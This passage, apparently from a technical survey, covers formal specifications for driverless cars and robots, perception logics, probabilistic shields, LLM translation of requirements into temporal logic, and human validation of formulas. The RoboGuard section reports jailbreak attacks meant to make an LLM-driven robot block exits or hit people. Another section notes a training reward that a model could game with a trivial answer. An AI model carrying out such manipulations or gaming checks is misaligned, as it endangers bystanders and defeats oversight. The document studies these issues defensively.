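Without a definition of "construction zone", nobody can measure how often the recognition software is right, because there is no agreed answer to compare its output with. But a definition alone would not have prevented the incidents, which Waymo's recall filing attributes to failures to recognize construction zones and a tendency to give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

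The remedy also made cars slow down when they detect that they "may be" in a construction zone. In the flood recall, slowing instead of stopping was the defect, because stopping is safer than driving into deep water, but a car that stops in a freeway lane can cause a collision. The specification for each rule therefore has to include how the car should respond when it is unsure whether the rule's condition holds.

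On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their repeated entry into construction zones an imminent hazard. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road before the cars can return. Waymo said the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

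California now defines some emergencies in a way that does not depend on perception. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, local emergency officials may send manufacturers a temporary "do not enter" zone. Driverless cars must stay out, and any already inside must leave. If the zone has exact boundaries, a program can compute the atom by comparing the car's position with them. The requirement to leave still needs a deadline before it can become a safety property.

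### Logics for detected objects

The formulas for the bus rule cover only one bus, but perception software usually lists every object it detects in each camera frame. In an example entry from *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), an object has the identity number 1, the class "car", a probability of 0.9 and a bounding box (a rectangle drawn around the object).

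Timed quality temporal logic (TQTL), which Adel Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced in 2018, can refer to these entries directly. It adds the quantifiers "for every object" (∀) and "there is an object" (∃) to temporal logic. It can also "freeze" the time of a frame, which means storing it so that the formula can compare it with the time of later frames. For example, one could require that perception software does not change its mind about a school bus within a second:

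G ∀b@x. (C(b) = schoolBus → G(τ − x ≤ 1 → C(b) = schoolBus))

C(b) is the class of object b, x is the stored time and τ is the time of the current frame. The formula means "For every object b in every frame, if b is classed as a school bus, then it is still classed as one in every frame over the next second." A practical version would make an exception for a bus that leaves the picture.

*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) explains why such consistency matters. Before an Uber test vehicle hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, several sensors had detected the person, but the software did not settle on one class for the object and so could not predict its path. The paper also shows a milder case from KITTI, a public collection of driving data, in which detection software labels a cyclist correctly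 in two frames and as a pedestrian in the next. If the requirement is too strict for real software, an engineer can instead require the right class in at least four of five frames.

TQTL cannot express how objects overlap, so Hekmatnejad and colleagues developed spatio-temporal perception logic (STPL), which treats each box as a set of points. A formula can take the intersection or union of two boxes and compare areas. Basic checks can then require, for example, that every three-dimensional box contains at least one lidar point, or that each car's box overlaps its earlier position by at least 10% for at least three frames, so that cars do not appear to jump across the picture.

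Such comparisons could also help when a vehicle's signals are hidden. Suppose the box around a bus measures 200 by 100 pixels, and the box around a truck covers 150 by 100 pixels of it. This overlap is 75% of the bus's box, so the atom "another box covers at least half of the bus" is true. If the truck is also closer to the car than the bus is, it may be hiding the bus's lights, which is a reason to keep *maybeOn* true even though the system detects no lights.

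Many of these checks do not require anyone to label the correct answer, so they are easy to run on large amounts of data. They can also reveal mistakes in human labels, and Hekmatnejad and colleagues found inconsistencies in public datasets. But software that consistently labels a school bus as a truck would satisfy the formula above, which tests only whether the label stays the same.

The logics also depend on identifying each object consistently over time. Hekmatnejad and colleagues assume, for the requirements that need it, that tracking software gives each object a unique number and keeps it across frames. Suppose a truck passes between the car and a stopped school bus, and the tracker changes the bus's number from 7 to 12. The effect on the rule "for every bus b, remain stopped until b's signal is off" depends on how the formula treats missing objects. If a missing object counts as having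 no signal, the car may leave while the truck is passing. If the car must stay stopped until the system detects that bus 7's signal is off, it waits forever, because no bus is numbered 7 anymore.

Existing tools for these logics monitor perception data but do not synthesize controllers. The STPL tool checks recorded data. Checking arbitrary formulas can take too long, so it focuses on a fragment that it can check in polynomial time. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that checks data against formulas in a closely related logic, STQL, while the system is running. *Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems* (Yang and Deshmukh) reports that, before pedestrians' boxes disappeared, this tool could warn that the pedestrians were about to be hidden.

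Synthesis from perception formulas would be much harder because they compare data from different frames and must work for any number of objects. It is more practical to have a monitor evaluate these formulas and report the results as atoms, such as *maybeOn*. A synthesis tool can then build a shield from a simpler formula that uses those atoms.

### From probabilities to permitted actions

The simplest way to turn a detection into an atom is to set a threshold, such as "the probability that the signal is on is at least 0.5". For the bus rule, two thresholds are better, because driving past children is much worse than waiting too long. The duty to stop could begin when the probability reaches 0.2 and end only when it falls below 0.01. However, the probability that a neural network outputs may not match how often it is right.

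A measured error rate is more reliable. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* proposes atoms with a statistical guarantee that the chance of a failed detection on the next input is below some limit, at a stated level of confidence. For example, if a detector recognizes the signal in all of 1,000 randomly chosen images of buses with their signals on, its miss rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. At ten images a second, a 0.3% miss rate would still mean one miss about every 33 seconds, and a single miss makes *released* true. Requiring several consecutive images without a signal would help, but less than it seems, because low sun or a dirty lens can cause many misses in a row.

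Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers. Engineers use labelled images held out from training to work out how large the sets must be to include the true answer in, say, 95% of cases. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, built a shield that permits an action only if it is safe for every answer in the set. For example, if the set for a bus's signal contains both "on" and "off", the car has to wait.

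The shield was tested in a simulation where a small robot stood in for an airplane following the centre line of a taxiway. A network estimated from camera images which of 15 combinations of position and heading the robot was in. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% or 99.5% reduced failures but made the sets larger, so the robot more often got stuck with no permitted action. At 95%, the robot completed its run more often than with a shield that treated the network's estimate as correct, but at the higher levels it did so less often.

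The 95% guarantee holds only if the images in operation come from the same distribution as those used for calibration. But a shield changes the robot's actions and therefore what its camera records. If the robot spends more time near the edge of the taxiway, where the network may be less accurate, the true answer may be missing from more than 5% of the sets. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new images with the shield running and repeating the calibration, but they leave open whether this secures the guarantee for individual steps and how to bound the risk over a whole run.

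In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) avoid this problem by measuring error rates separately for each true state. How often a network misses a signal that is on does not depend on how often the car meets such signals. Because the data are limited, they calculate a range for each error rate. The shield then uses everything observed so far to calculate a range for the probability of each state. It permits an action only if the action is safe with at least a chosen probability throughout that range.

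Their worked example can be applied to a waiting car. Suppose the probability that the bus's signal is off is between 0.4 and 0.6. The detector reports "off" in 70% to 90% of cases when the signal is off, and in 20% to 40% of cases when it is on. Now it reports "off". The most pessimistic combination gives a probability of

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54

that the signal really is off, while the most optimistic gives 0.87. A shield that requires at least 0.6 therefore keeps the car waiting. A shield that used only the middle of each range would calculate 0.73 and let it go.

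### How much certainty is left

For this method, Scarbro and Mangal prove a guarantee with two layers of probability. Let β be the probability that the shield requires before permitting an action, and let γ be the probability that a correctly permitted action keeps the system within a chosen set of safe states. If the true error rates lie within the measured ranges, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)^H. The engineer chooses the confidence level for the ranges, such as 95%.

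The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. With γ = 1 and β = 0.95, the strictest setting tested, it is 36% for 20 steps. A car that waits at a school bus for 20 seconds and makes ten decisions a second takes 200 steps, for which the guarantee is practically zero. A 99% guarantee over 200 steps would require a β of about 0.99995. These are lower limits, and a system may be much safer in practice.

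The experiments show how difficult the trade-off can be. The table gives results for two simulated tasks, with each shield set to minimize failures. Each row is based on 200 runs.

| Task | Information the shield uses | Failed | Got stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane taxiing | latest observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| Airplane taxiing | all observations, single error rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
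| Airplane taxiing | all observations, ranges of error rates | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Avoiding obstacles | all observations, single error rates | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Avoiding obstacles | all observations, ranges of error rates | 6% | 80% | 14% |

Using ranges reduced failures in both tasks, but a quarter of the taxiing runs still failed. In the obstacle task, the shield with ranges avoided failures largely by getting stuck, which may be acceptable for a car waiting at a school bus but not for one in a freeway lane. In a separate taxiing comparison using perception data from the 2025 study, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, while the shield with ranges failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%.

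Better perception makes the choice of shield less important. In a task where a cart balances a pole, each observation almost reveals the true state, and every shield tested could finish 97% to 99% of runs without getting stuck. The method with ranges was too slow for this task, which has 82 states, and for a larger one with 344. Scarbro and Mangal also assume the system's dynamics are known exactly, as in earlier work on shields.

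The guarantee covers only errors that somebody has measured. If snow makes a detector miss more signals than the measured range allows, the guarantee no longer applies. For the Austin incident, engineers would also have needed to know how often remote workers give a wrong answer about a school bus. They would first need to define "closed road", because people who label images using different definitions will get different error rates for the same software.

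## Language models that translate requirements into formulas

Writing formulas by hand takes time and expert help, so researchers are testing whether large language models can translate requirements into them. The model receives a requirement in ordinary English, sometimes with a list of atoms and their meanings, and returns a formula in LTL or a related logic. Unlike structured English such as FRETish, this approach accepts any sentence.

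### Scoring a translation

The simplest score is text match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to an expert's reference formula. This rejects many correct answers. For example, "Never pass the bus" can be written as G ¬passed or ¬F passed, which are true of exactly the same runs.

A better test is logical equivalence. A software library for LTL such as Spot can check whether any run satisfies one formula but not the other. This test accepts both versions of the bus rule and rejects wrong answers that look right. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) gives the example of (p U q) → r and p U (q → r), which differ only in their brackets. Suppose p is true and q is false at step 1, q is true at step 2, and r is never true. The first formula is false because p U q holds and r does not. The second is true because q → r already holds at step 1, where q is false.

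One can also compare two formulas on sample runs and count how often they agree. This is useful for logics in which no procedure can decide equivalence, but it can miss differences. For example, "stopped U green" and "stopped W green" agree on every run in which the light eventually turns green, so only a run in which it never does can distinguish them. None of the evaluations described below uses this score.

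All these scores depend on the reference formula, which can be doubtful. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, discuss a requirement that an aircraft's attitude angle be a weighted average from two navigation modules, unless the system switches to a single module or GPS returns. Their reference formula uses strong until, so it also requires one of those two events to happen eventually, a condition absent from the English. Weak until would fit better, but a strict equivalence check would mark it wrong.

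### Asking a model directly

The simplest design is a prompt with instructions and perhaps a few examples. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested six off-the-shelf models this way. They took 15 requirements from seven real software documents, ran each model five times on each requirement, and judged the resulting 450 formulas by hand.

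| Model | Correct per attempt | At least one of five correct | Agreement between attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 83% | 93% | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% | 93% | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 87% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 93% | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B | 69% | 93% | 0.50 |
| GPT 5-mini | 63% | 87% | 0.43 |

The last column gives the share of attempt pairs that produced the same formula, ignoring atom names and redundant brackets. GPT 5.2 scored lowest here partly because it wrote equivalent formulas in different ways. Repeated attempts help only if somebody can recognize the correct formula among them.

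The most common errors were leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases) and defining atoms badly (29), for example by packing several conditions into one. Short requirements could be harder than long ones. Only 17% of attempts succeeded on a rule that permits manual override except under two conditions, e and h. A typical answer was G((auto ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X override), where *auto* means that automatic mode is active. This permits the override when neither condition holds but leaves out G((e ∨ h) → ¬override), which forbids it when either does. A translation of the bus rule would contain the same error if it let the car go after a release but did not forbid it to go before.

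Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) built a larger and harder test in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*. They randomly generated 897 different formulas, added rewritten versions of many of them, turned them all into English using fixed rules, and had three language models paraphrase the results. With a few examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 69% correctly and GPT-5.5 67%. Accuracy fell as formulas became larger and more deeply nested. The length of the English sentence had little effect once the team accounted for formula size and nesting.

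Some failures came from the test sentences. After the team reviewed the paraphrases that no model had translated correctly and rewrote many of them (29% of all paraphrases in the test), average scores rose by 9 to 11 percentage points. The test also uses random formulas, which are stranger than most that engineers need, so it shows where models start to fail more than how well they handle ordinary requirements. But ordinary wording can also be hard to translate. Opus 4.7 scored only 48% when the team replaced placeholders such as "prop_1" with instructions for a robot moving between coloured regions.

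Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the scores probably understate what direct prompting can now achieve.

### Trees converted by fixed rules

Ma and colleagues first tried direct prompting on 112 requirements for two spacecraft systems. GPT-4o found 98.5% of the atoms but combined them correctly in only 49 formulas (43.8%). Their system, Req2LTL, therefore uses the language model to take the sentence apart and an ordinary program to assemble the formula:

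1. The model finds the outermost layer of the requirement, such as "always" or "in navigation mode".
2. It removes temporal phrases and splits the rest at words such as "and", "if" and "until", layer by layer, until only basic statements remain.
3. It rewrites each basic statement as a variable, a comparison and a value, such as temperature > 50. The result is a tree in a notation called OnionL.
4. The program checks that every operator in the tree has the right number of parts, then converts the tree into LTL by fixed rules.

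With GPT-4o, this method got 88.4% of the requirements right, compared with 65.2% for the best earlier method tested. Accuracy fell to 65.2% without the tree, and to 58.9% with the tree but without the step-by-step procedure. The requirements are confidential, so other researchers cannot repeat the test.

The fixed rules guarantee a well-formed formula, but they preserve any mistake in the tree. In one of the paper's examples, a warning light must eventually come on if the temperature exceeds 50 in valid mode. Ma and colleagues describe a tree with the if–then statement inside "eventually". Read literally, that tree gives G(valid → F(temperature > 50 → light)). A system could satisfy this formula without ever turning on the light, as long as the temperature kept returning to 50 or below. The intended formula is presumably G(valid → (temperature > 50 → F light)).

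Ma and colleagues attribute the 13 remaining errors to ambiguous or incomplete requirements. One required a control system to start adjusting its heading "as soon as possible". The model translated this as "eventually", while the experts wanted "at the next step".

### Small models with a grammar and a solver

The largest models usually run on a provider's servers, which may rule them out for confidential requirements. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) uses models of 4 to 14 billion parameters that a company can run on its own computers. The system searches a collection of 137 examples for those most similar to the new requirement and adds them to the prompt. As the model writes, a component blocks symbols that would break the grammar of LTL. A parser then checks the formula and sends any error message back to the model. Finally, a solver checks whether all the formulas can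 be true together.

On 70 requirements, the best versions of the system raised the share of correct translations from 7% to 40% for Mistral-7B and from 69% to 79% for Qwen2.5-14B. The stored examples contributed most. When Qwen had only the component that enforces the grammar and a description of that grammar, 97% of its formulas were valid but only 50% were correct, fewer than with no help.

The team also tested Qwen on 36 harder requirements. It scored 75%, but 15 of the requirements had the same structure as a stored example. When the team removed the matching examples, the score fell to 50%, or 64% if other plausible readings also counted. For example, the requirement "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually" is ambiguous. The reference formula applies when at least one of a and b is false. Without the matching example, Qwen took the condition to mean that both are false.

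The solver sometimes exposes a mistranslation. One test had three requirements: every request must be granted, no request shall be granted, and some request will be made. These do conflict, but the model translated the second as "there are never any requests". The solver therefore reported a conflict between that formula and the third requirement, which shows an engineer where to look. The solver would not expose a mistranslation that conflicts with no other requirement.

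### Starting from whole documents

In practice, requirements are often scattered through manuals, so somebody has to find them first. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Formal Specifications from Documents Using LLMs for Automated Testing*, collected 37 documents for two drone control programs and one self-driving system. Two experts extracted 603 formulas from them as a reference. When language models produced formulas directly from a document, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 51.7% of the reference formulas, GPT-4o 47.1% and Llama 3.1 45.4%.

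Li and colleagues describe two typical errors. The first is oversimplification. The models produced many plain limits, such as G(distance ≤ maximum), and missed more complex behaviour. They also split single rules into redundant parts. From the sentence "It will climb or descend at up to 2.5m/s", one model produced two formulas:

G(climbing → G(verticalSpeed ≤ 2.5))

G(descending → G(verticalSpeed ≥ −2.5))

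Li and colleagues call this split technically correct but unnecessary. However, the inner "always" changes the meaning. Once the drone has climbed, the upper limit applies for the rest of the run, even if the pilot later switches to a faster flight mode.

The second error is fabrication, where the model adds details missing from the document. One manual mentioned a setting that determines whether a drone faces the vehicle it is following or points in the same direction as that vehicle. The manual gave no values, but the model assigned 0 to "same direction" and 1 to "towards the vehicle". The correct values are 2 and 1, so only the second guess was right.

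The team's improved method reduced both problems by having the model first mark the sentences that contain requirements and then translate each one. Claude's accuracy rose to 71.6%, and the share of its formulas that were wrong fell from 16.6% to 14.5%. Each formula also comes with its source sentence, so a person can check whether the document supports it.

The language models did far better than an earlier specialized translator. He, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) trained *DeepSTL*, a neural network, to translate English into signal temporal logic. Few public examples existed, so they generated random formulas with matching English sentences. DeepSTL worked well on the sentence patterns it had learned, but Li and colleagues found that it failed on most sentences from real manuals. For the document with the most requirements, 44, DeepSTL produced 2 correct formulas from the sentences Claude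 had marked, while Claude produced 28.

Agentic pipelines divide the work further among several language-model calls with separate roles, and combine them with other software. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage pipeline that used Gemini 3.1 Pro on descriptions of three robot tasks, such as delivering coffee. The first stage extracts requirements, the second discards those that the verification tool cannot check, and the third translates the rest into queries for that tool. The team tested each stage separately, giving it correct input.

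- Extraction missed 28 of 71 requirements. It also added some that the text did not contain, such as a safe following distance.
- The filter classified 63 of the 71 requirements correctly and kept 94% of those that the tool could check.
- Of 72 translated queries, 25 matched the reference text. A language model acting as judge accepted another 31 as equivalent, which raised the score from 34.7% to 77.8%.

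If errors at the three stages were independent, only about 44% of the checkable requirements would get through the pipeline without an error. The translation score also depends heavily on the judge. In one scenario, the judge accepted all 25 queries that ran but did not match the reference.

### Numbers and time limits

Many of these tests involve no arithmetic. Bayat and colleagues mostly used placeholders, and the models that Newcomb and Ochoa tested reduced each condition to a letter. Tests based on technical documents cover more. The atoms in Ma and colleagues' requirements include comparisons and weighted sums, many of Li and colleagues' formulas contain numerical limits, and Tagliaferro and colleagues' queries contain distances and time bounds. Because Ma and colleagues were translating into plain LTL, though, they excluded requirements with explicit deadlines, such as "within 5 seconds".

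Copying numbers from a text seems easier than handling numbers the text leaves out. Req2LTL made almost no errors in variables or thresholds. But a faithful translation of the Texas bus law, for example, would omit the stopping-distance guard and so be unrealizable. A model that added the guard would improve the rule, but by Li and colleagues' standard it would have fabricated a condition. A translator should therefore mark such additions so that an engineer can approve them separately.

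### Constraints written while a robot is running

Some rules are too general to translate in advance. "Do not harm anyone" implies different restrictions in an empty corridor and a crowded office. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which translates such rules for the robot's current surroundings. It supervises a robot whose plans come from another language model. That model takes instructions from users, who may try to trick it into doing harm.

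RoboGuard's own language model receives the general rules, a description of the robot's abilities and its current map of places and objects, but not the user's instructions, so a user cannot manipulate it directly. It reasons through each rule and writes LTL constraints on specific actions, such as G ¬goto(region_2). An ordinary program then checks the proposed plan against these constraints and replaces the plan if it violates them. In one test, the robot's map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard imposed no restrictions. After the robot found a person, RoboGuard added a constraint that stopped the robot from driving into them.

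In simulation, Ravichandran and colleagues tried to make the robot carry out seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit and colliding with a person. Their strongest attack on the unprotected robot succeeded in 92.3% of cases, and RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%. When attackers could see and adapt to RoboGuard's constraints and the robot's map, 5.2% of attacks succeeded. The robot still completed all its harmless tasks. In tests with a real robot, RoboGuard reduced the success rate of the same kind of attack from 100% to 0%.

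The final plan provably satisfies the generated constraints, so the failures occurred when the language model wrote the wrong constraints, for example because it did not identify a hammer as a possible weapon. In a separate test, removing the step-by-step reasoning raised the share of successful attacks from 4.3% to 12.8%. The method also needs an accurate map.

### The circularity objection

A formal specification is meant to remove the need to trust a learned controller. If a language model writes the specification, the proof that the controller obeys it depends on another learned system, whose translation of the requirement nobody has verified.

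Automatic checks address only part of this objection. Quansah and Bonnah trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 180,000 pairs of requirements and formulas, and used Spot to reject formulas that every run satisfies or that no run satisfies. Only 28% of the model's translations were equivalent to the reference, compared with 15% for GPT-4o with examples on the same test. The checks missed 72% of the wrong translations, so more than half of all translations were wrong but passed. In a sample of 100 such errors, 41 involved the grouping of operators and 28 confusion between similar operators, such as U and W.

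The team also rewarded the model during training for passing the checks, which raised the share of equivalent translations from 18% to 28%. But this reward did not depend on the meaning of the requirement, so a model that answered "eventually p" every time would have earned the full reward.

A person can also check the formula. Bayat and colleagues' system uses fixed rules to translate it back into English, then asks the user to approve the result before synthesis begins. This prevents a language model from altering the meaning at this step. If the translating model wrote the explanation, it may describe the original requirement instead of the formula. The English can still be ambiguous, however. The system renders p U q as "p holds until q holds", which doesn't tell the user that q must eventually hold. Bayat and colleagues have not yet measured how this confirmation step affects the resulting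 controllers.

Ma and colleagues show engineers a diagram of the tree, and experts used it to correct all 13 wrong formulas within ten minutes. But the experts already had reference formulas, so the result shows that the errors were easy to repair, not that engineers would have noticed them. Other systems ask the user questions to choose between candidate formulas.

Human translators can misread requirements too. Andresel and colleagues point out that no authoritative reference exists for translating informal requirements, and Ma and colleagues' annotators had to settle disagreements by discussion. On this view, a language model's drafts need the same review as a person's. Such review is reasonable for rules written before deployment, but RoboGuard writes new constraints while the robot is running, when nobody has time to review each one. Engineers can review its general rules in advance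 and measure how often its constraints fail in tests, but the guarantee for any particular scene still depends on how the model interprets that scene.

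## Checking that a formula says what was meant

A proof can show that a controller obeys a formula. Validation is the separate task of checking that the formula describes what the engineer intended. No proof can replace it, because a proof relates formal objects and an intention is not a formal object. The engineer could write the intention as a second formula and prove the two equivalent, but a person would still have to compare the second formula, or its consequences, with the intention.

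Mistakes at this stage can be serious. Nancy Leveson, a software safety expert quoted in *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), attributes virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements rather than errors in carrying them out. For example, the remedy for Waymo's school bus recall changed which of two requirements came first.

### People reading formulas

Researchers often call temporal logic "interpretable". Every symbol has an exact meaning, so a person should be able to read a formula and predict what a system will do. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims. Three cited supporting research from the social sciences, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

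The team then ran a test with 62 adults. Each participant saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and an STL formula that restricted the blue team's moves. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win, no plan could satisfy it, or some plan could satisfy it and still lose. The opposing players never moved, and the formulas had only 17 to 49 symbols.

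Participants answered 45% of the questions correctly on average (standard deviation 20 percentage points). Random guessing among three answers would give 33%, but half the formulas were valid, so someone who approved every formula without reading it would have scored about 50%.

Participants tended to approve formulas, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about ones that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In safety work, approving a bad formula is more dangerous than rejecting a good one, which only wastes time. A reader who pictures a careful driver approaching a school bus will find nothing wrong with the Stop formula, because its loophole appears only when a car speeds up to escape the duty.

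Unfamiliar symbols do not fully explain the low scores. Some participants saw a formula as indented English or as a decision tree, but neither format changed scores significantly, although people preferred the English. The 13 participants who knew formal methods were very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Greater familiarity was only weakly associated with higher scores.

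Siu and colleagues also describe older experiments by Rick Vinter, in which trained readers reasoned less strictly when a specification referred to real things. Readers could easily make this mistake with the bus rule, because *released* sounds like permission from the bus driver, but by definition it is also true whenever a sensor reports that the bus has moved.

Hurley and colleagues tried to improve the results by making people work through examples. They gave 55 participants a similar game with only two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. One group just answered. Participants in the other two groups had to draw three winning runs before approving a formula, or one losing run before rejecting it. In one of these two groups, a program also checked whether each run satisfied the formula.

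| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, and average accuracy was 65% overall, with a standard deviation of 15 points. When a formula was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn runs that satisfied it. They understood the formula well enough to satisfy it, but did not find a run that satisfied it and still lost. One participant described a better approach, which was to imagine a robot trying to get caught and check whether the formula would stop it.

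The two averages are not comparable, because participants chose from three answers in the first study and two in the second. They also do not show how often engineers approve faulty specifications. Most participants were new to both the game and the logic and had a single session, while engineers know their system and have tools, colleagues and more time. In other ways the task was easier than real validation, because the opponents stood still and everybody knew exactly what counted as winning. If people struggle even with this task, a formula can have an exact meaning and still be hard to check.

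### People writing formulas

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how students and researchers understand LTL. They used a first round with 90 students to develop questions, then tested three more groups. The table shows the share of wrong answers when people translated in each direction.

| Group | From LTL to English | From English to LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used or studied LTL | 15% | 28% |
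| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

Writing formulas was therefore much harder than reading them, even for researchers. The reading scores look far better than those in the grid games, but the tasks differ, since a person can translate a formula into English correctly without seeing everything it allows.

The most common writing error was to leave out "always". Suppose the car must be stopped one step after any step at which a bus's signal is on. The correct formula is G(signal → X stopped). Without the G, it becomes signal → X stopped, which concerns only the first step. Consider this run:

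| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | off | on | on |
| Car | moving | moving | moving |

The signal is off at step 1, so the shorter formula is true whatever the car does later. The correct formula is false, because the signal is on at step 2 and the car is still moving at step 3.

Another error concerns "eventually". Some people assume that it refers to the first suitable moment, but it can refer to any. Suppose an engineer expresses "the car halts at the bus and then stays until released" as F(halted ∧ (v = 0 W released)), and the following happens:

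| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | on | on | on | on | off |
| Car | halted | moving | halted | halted | moving |

The car moves at step 2 without a release, which violates the Remain formula. The engineer's formula is still true because "eventually" can refer to step 3, and the car waits correctly from then on. Fifteen students and several researchers made this kind of mistake when asked to express in a formula that a light is on at exactly one step. Greenman and colleagues found the assumption behind this mistake in a published robotics paper.

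Many participants also confused the two kinds of until. About half of the 57 students, and nine of the 11 who thought aloud, thought strong until did not require the second event to happen. An engineer with this misconception might mistakenly choose strong until for the bus rule.

All the students came from one university, and participants answered abstract questions without the software they might normally use. However, software may not expose a misconception, because if an engineer makes the same mistake in both the system and its formula, a model checker will report that the system satisfies the formula.

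*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* describes a free online tutor that Prasad, Greenman and colleagues built from these findings to help people practise. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them wrongly. A missing "always" was again the most common problem, in 29% of the wrong answers. The tutor builds its wrong options from errors already in its catalogue and gives learners more questions on their weak points, so these shares are not a fair sample of people's misconceptions. They also don't show whether the tutor helps people write better formulas.

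### Checks that a program can run

A program can find formulas that nobody would have intended, although it cannot compare a formula with an intention. Suppose an engineer writes the second duty of the bus rule as G((duty ∧ halted) → v = 0), to require that a car that has halted stand still. *Halted* already includes v = 0, so the formula is true of every run and requires nothing. A solver can detect this by searching for a run that violates it and finding none.

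**Vacuity.** A system satisfies a rule vacuously if it does so only because the rule's condition never arises. For example, the guard in *duty* requires d ≥ v²/(2b), with speed in metres per second. If a programmer supplies the speed in km/h by mistake, the guard requires almost 400 metres instead of 31 for a car travelling at 35 mph (about 56 km/h). If the car can detect the bus's signal only within 150 metres, *duty* stays false as long as the car keeps its speed, so the car can drive straight past the bus and still satisfy the Stop formula.

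A program can catch this by testing whether G ¬duty also holds. If it does, *duty* never became true, so the run provides no evidence that the car obeys the rule. The program should check each run separately, because a car that brakes early enough will at some point be slow enough to make *duty* true even with the wrong units, and the full set of tests may then look fine.

A controller's choices can also cause vacuity. A car satisfies Remain if it never halts near a bus, and the loophole in Stop lets it avoid halting there. Engineers therefore need to check a synthesized controller for vacuity too, even though it provably satisfies its specification.

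**Coverage** measures how much of a specification a set of tests exercises. *Released* becomes true when the bus moves, its driver waves or the signal turns off. If the signal turns off at the end of every test, an error in the definition of *wave* will go unnoticed.

In *LawBreaker* (2022), Sun, Poskitt and colleagues used coverage to test Apollo, Baidu's driving system. They wrote 24 Chinese traffic laws as temporal formulas, and their program generated simulated traffic to try to make Apollo violate each formula in as many different ways as possible. Apollo broke 14 of the laws, and 173 of the generated tests ended in accidents.

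Such a search finds violations of the formula, and the formula may differ from the law. Under the Chinese rule for yellow lights, vehicles that have crossed the stop line "can continue to pass". The team's formula requires a car at the line to be moving within two time steps. A car that stays where it is violates the formula, although the law permits it to go and doesn't require it to.

Coverage can also reveal behaviour that no rule restricts. An engineer changes what the controller does and checks whether any formula becomes false. If the engineer makes the car accelerate when the signal comes on too late for it to stop, Stop and Remain both stay true, which shows that a rule is missing for that case.

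In **mutation**, a program makes a small change to the formula and looks for a run on which the two versions give different verdicts. An engineer then decides which verdict is right. The table shows this for the Remain formula, G((duty ∧ halted) → (v = 0 W released)).

| Change | Run on which the versions disagree | Original | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out G | The car reaches the bus later in the run, halts and leaves too early | violated | satisfied |
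| Replace W with U | The signal never goes off and the car waits forever | satisfied | violated |
| Replace v = 0 with d ≥ 0 | The car halts 10 metres back, then rolls forward 5 metres before a release | violated | satisfied |

The first two runs confirm the original. The law forbids a stopped driver to "proceed", so for the third run an engineer has to decide whether rolling a few metres closer to the bus counts as proceeding. The engineer may not have thought about this question before.

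Random changes are often useless. For example, adding ¬released to the condition of Remain gives a formula that is true of exactly the same runs. In LTL, a program can detect and discard such equivalent formulas. Other changes produce formulas so strange that no person would have meant them. Prasad and colleagues therefore generate changes from known misconceptions, such as dropping a G. They do this to write quiz questions, but the same changes would suit validation because they resemble mistakes that engineers make.

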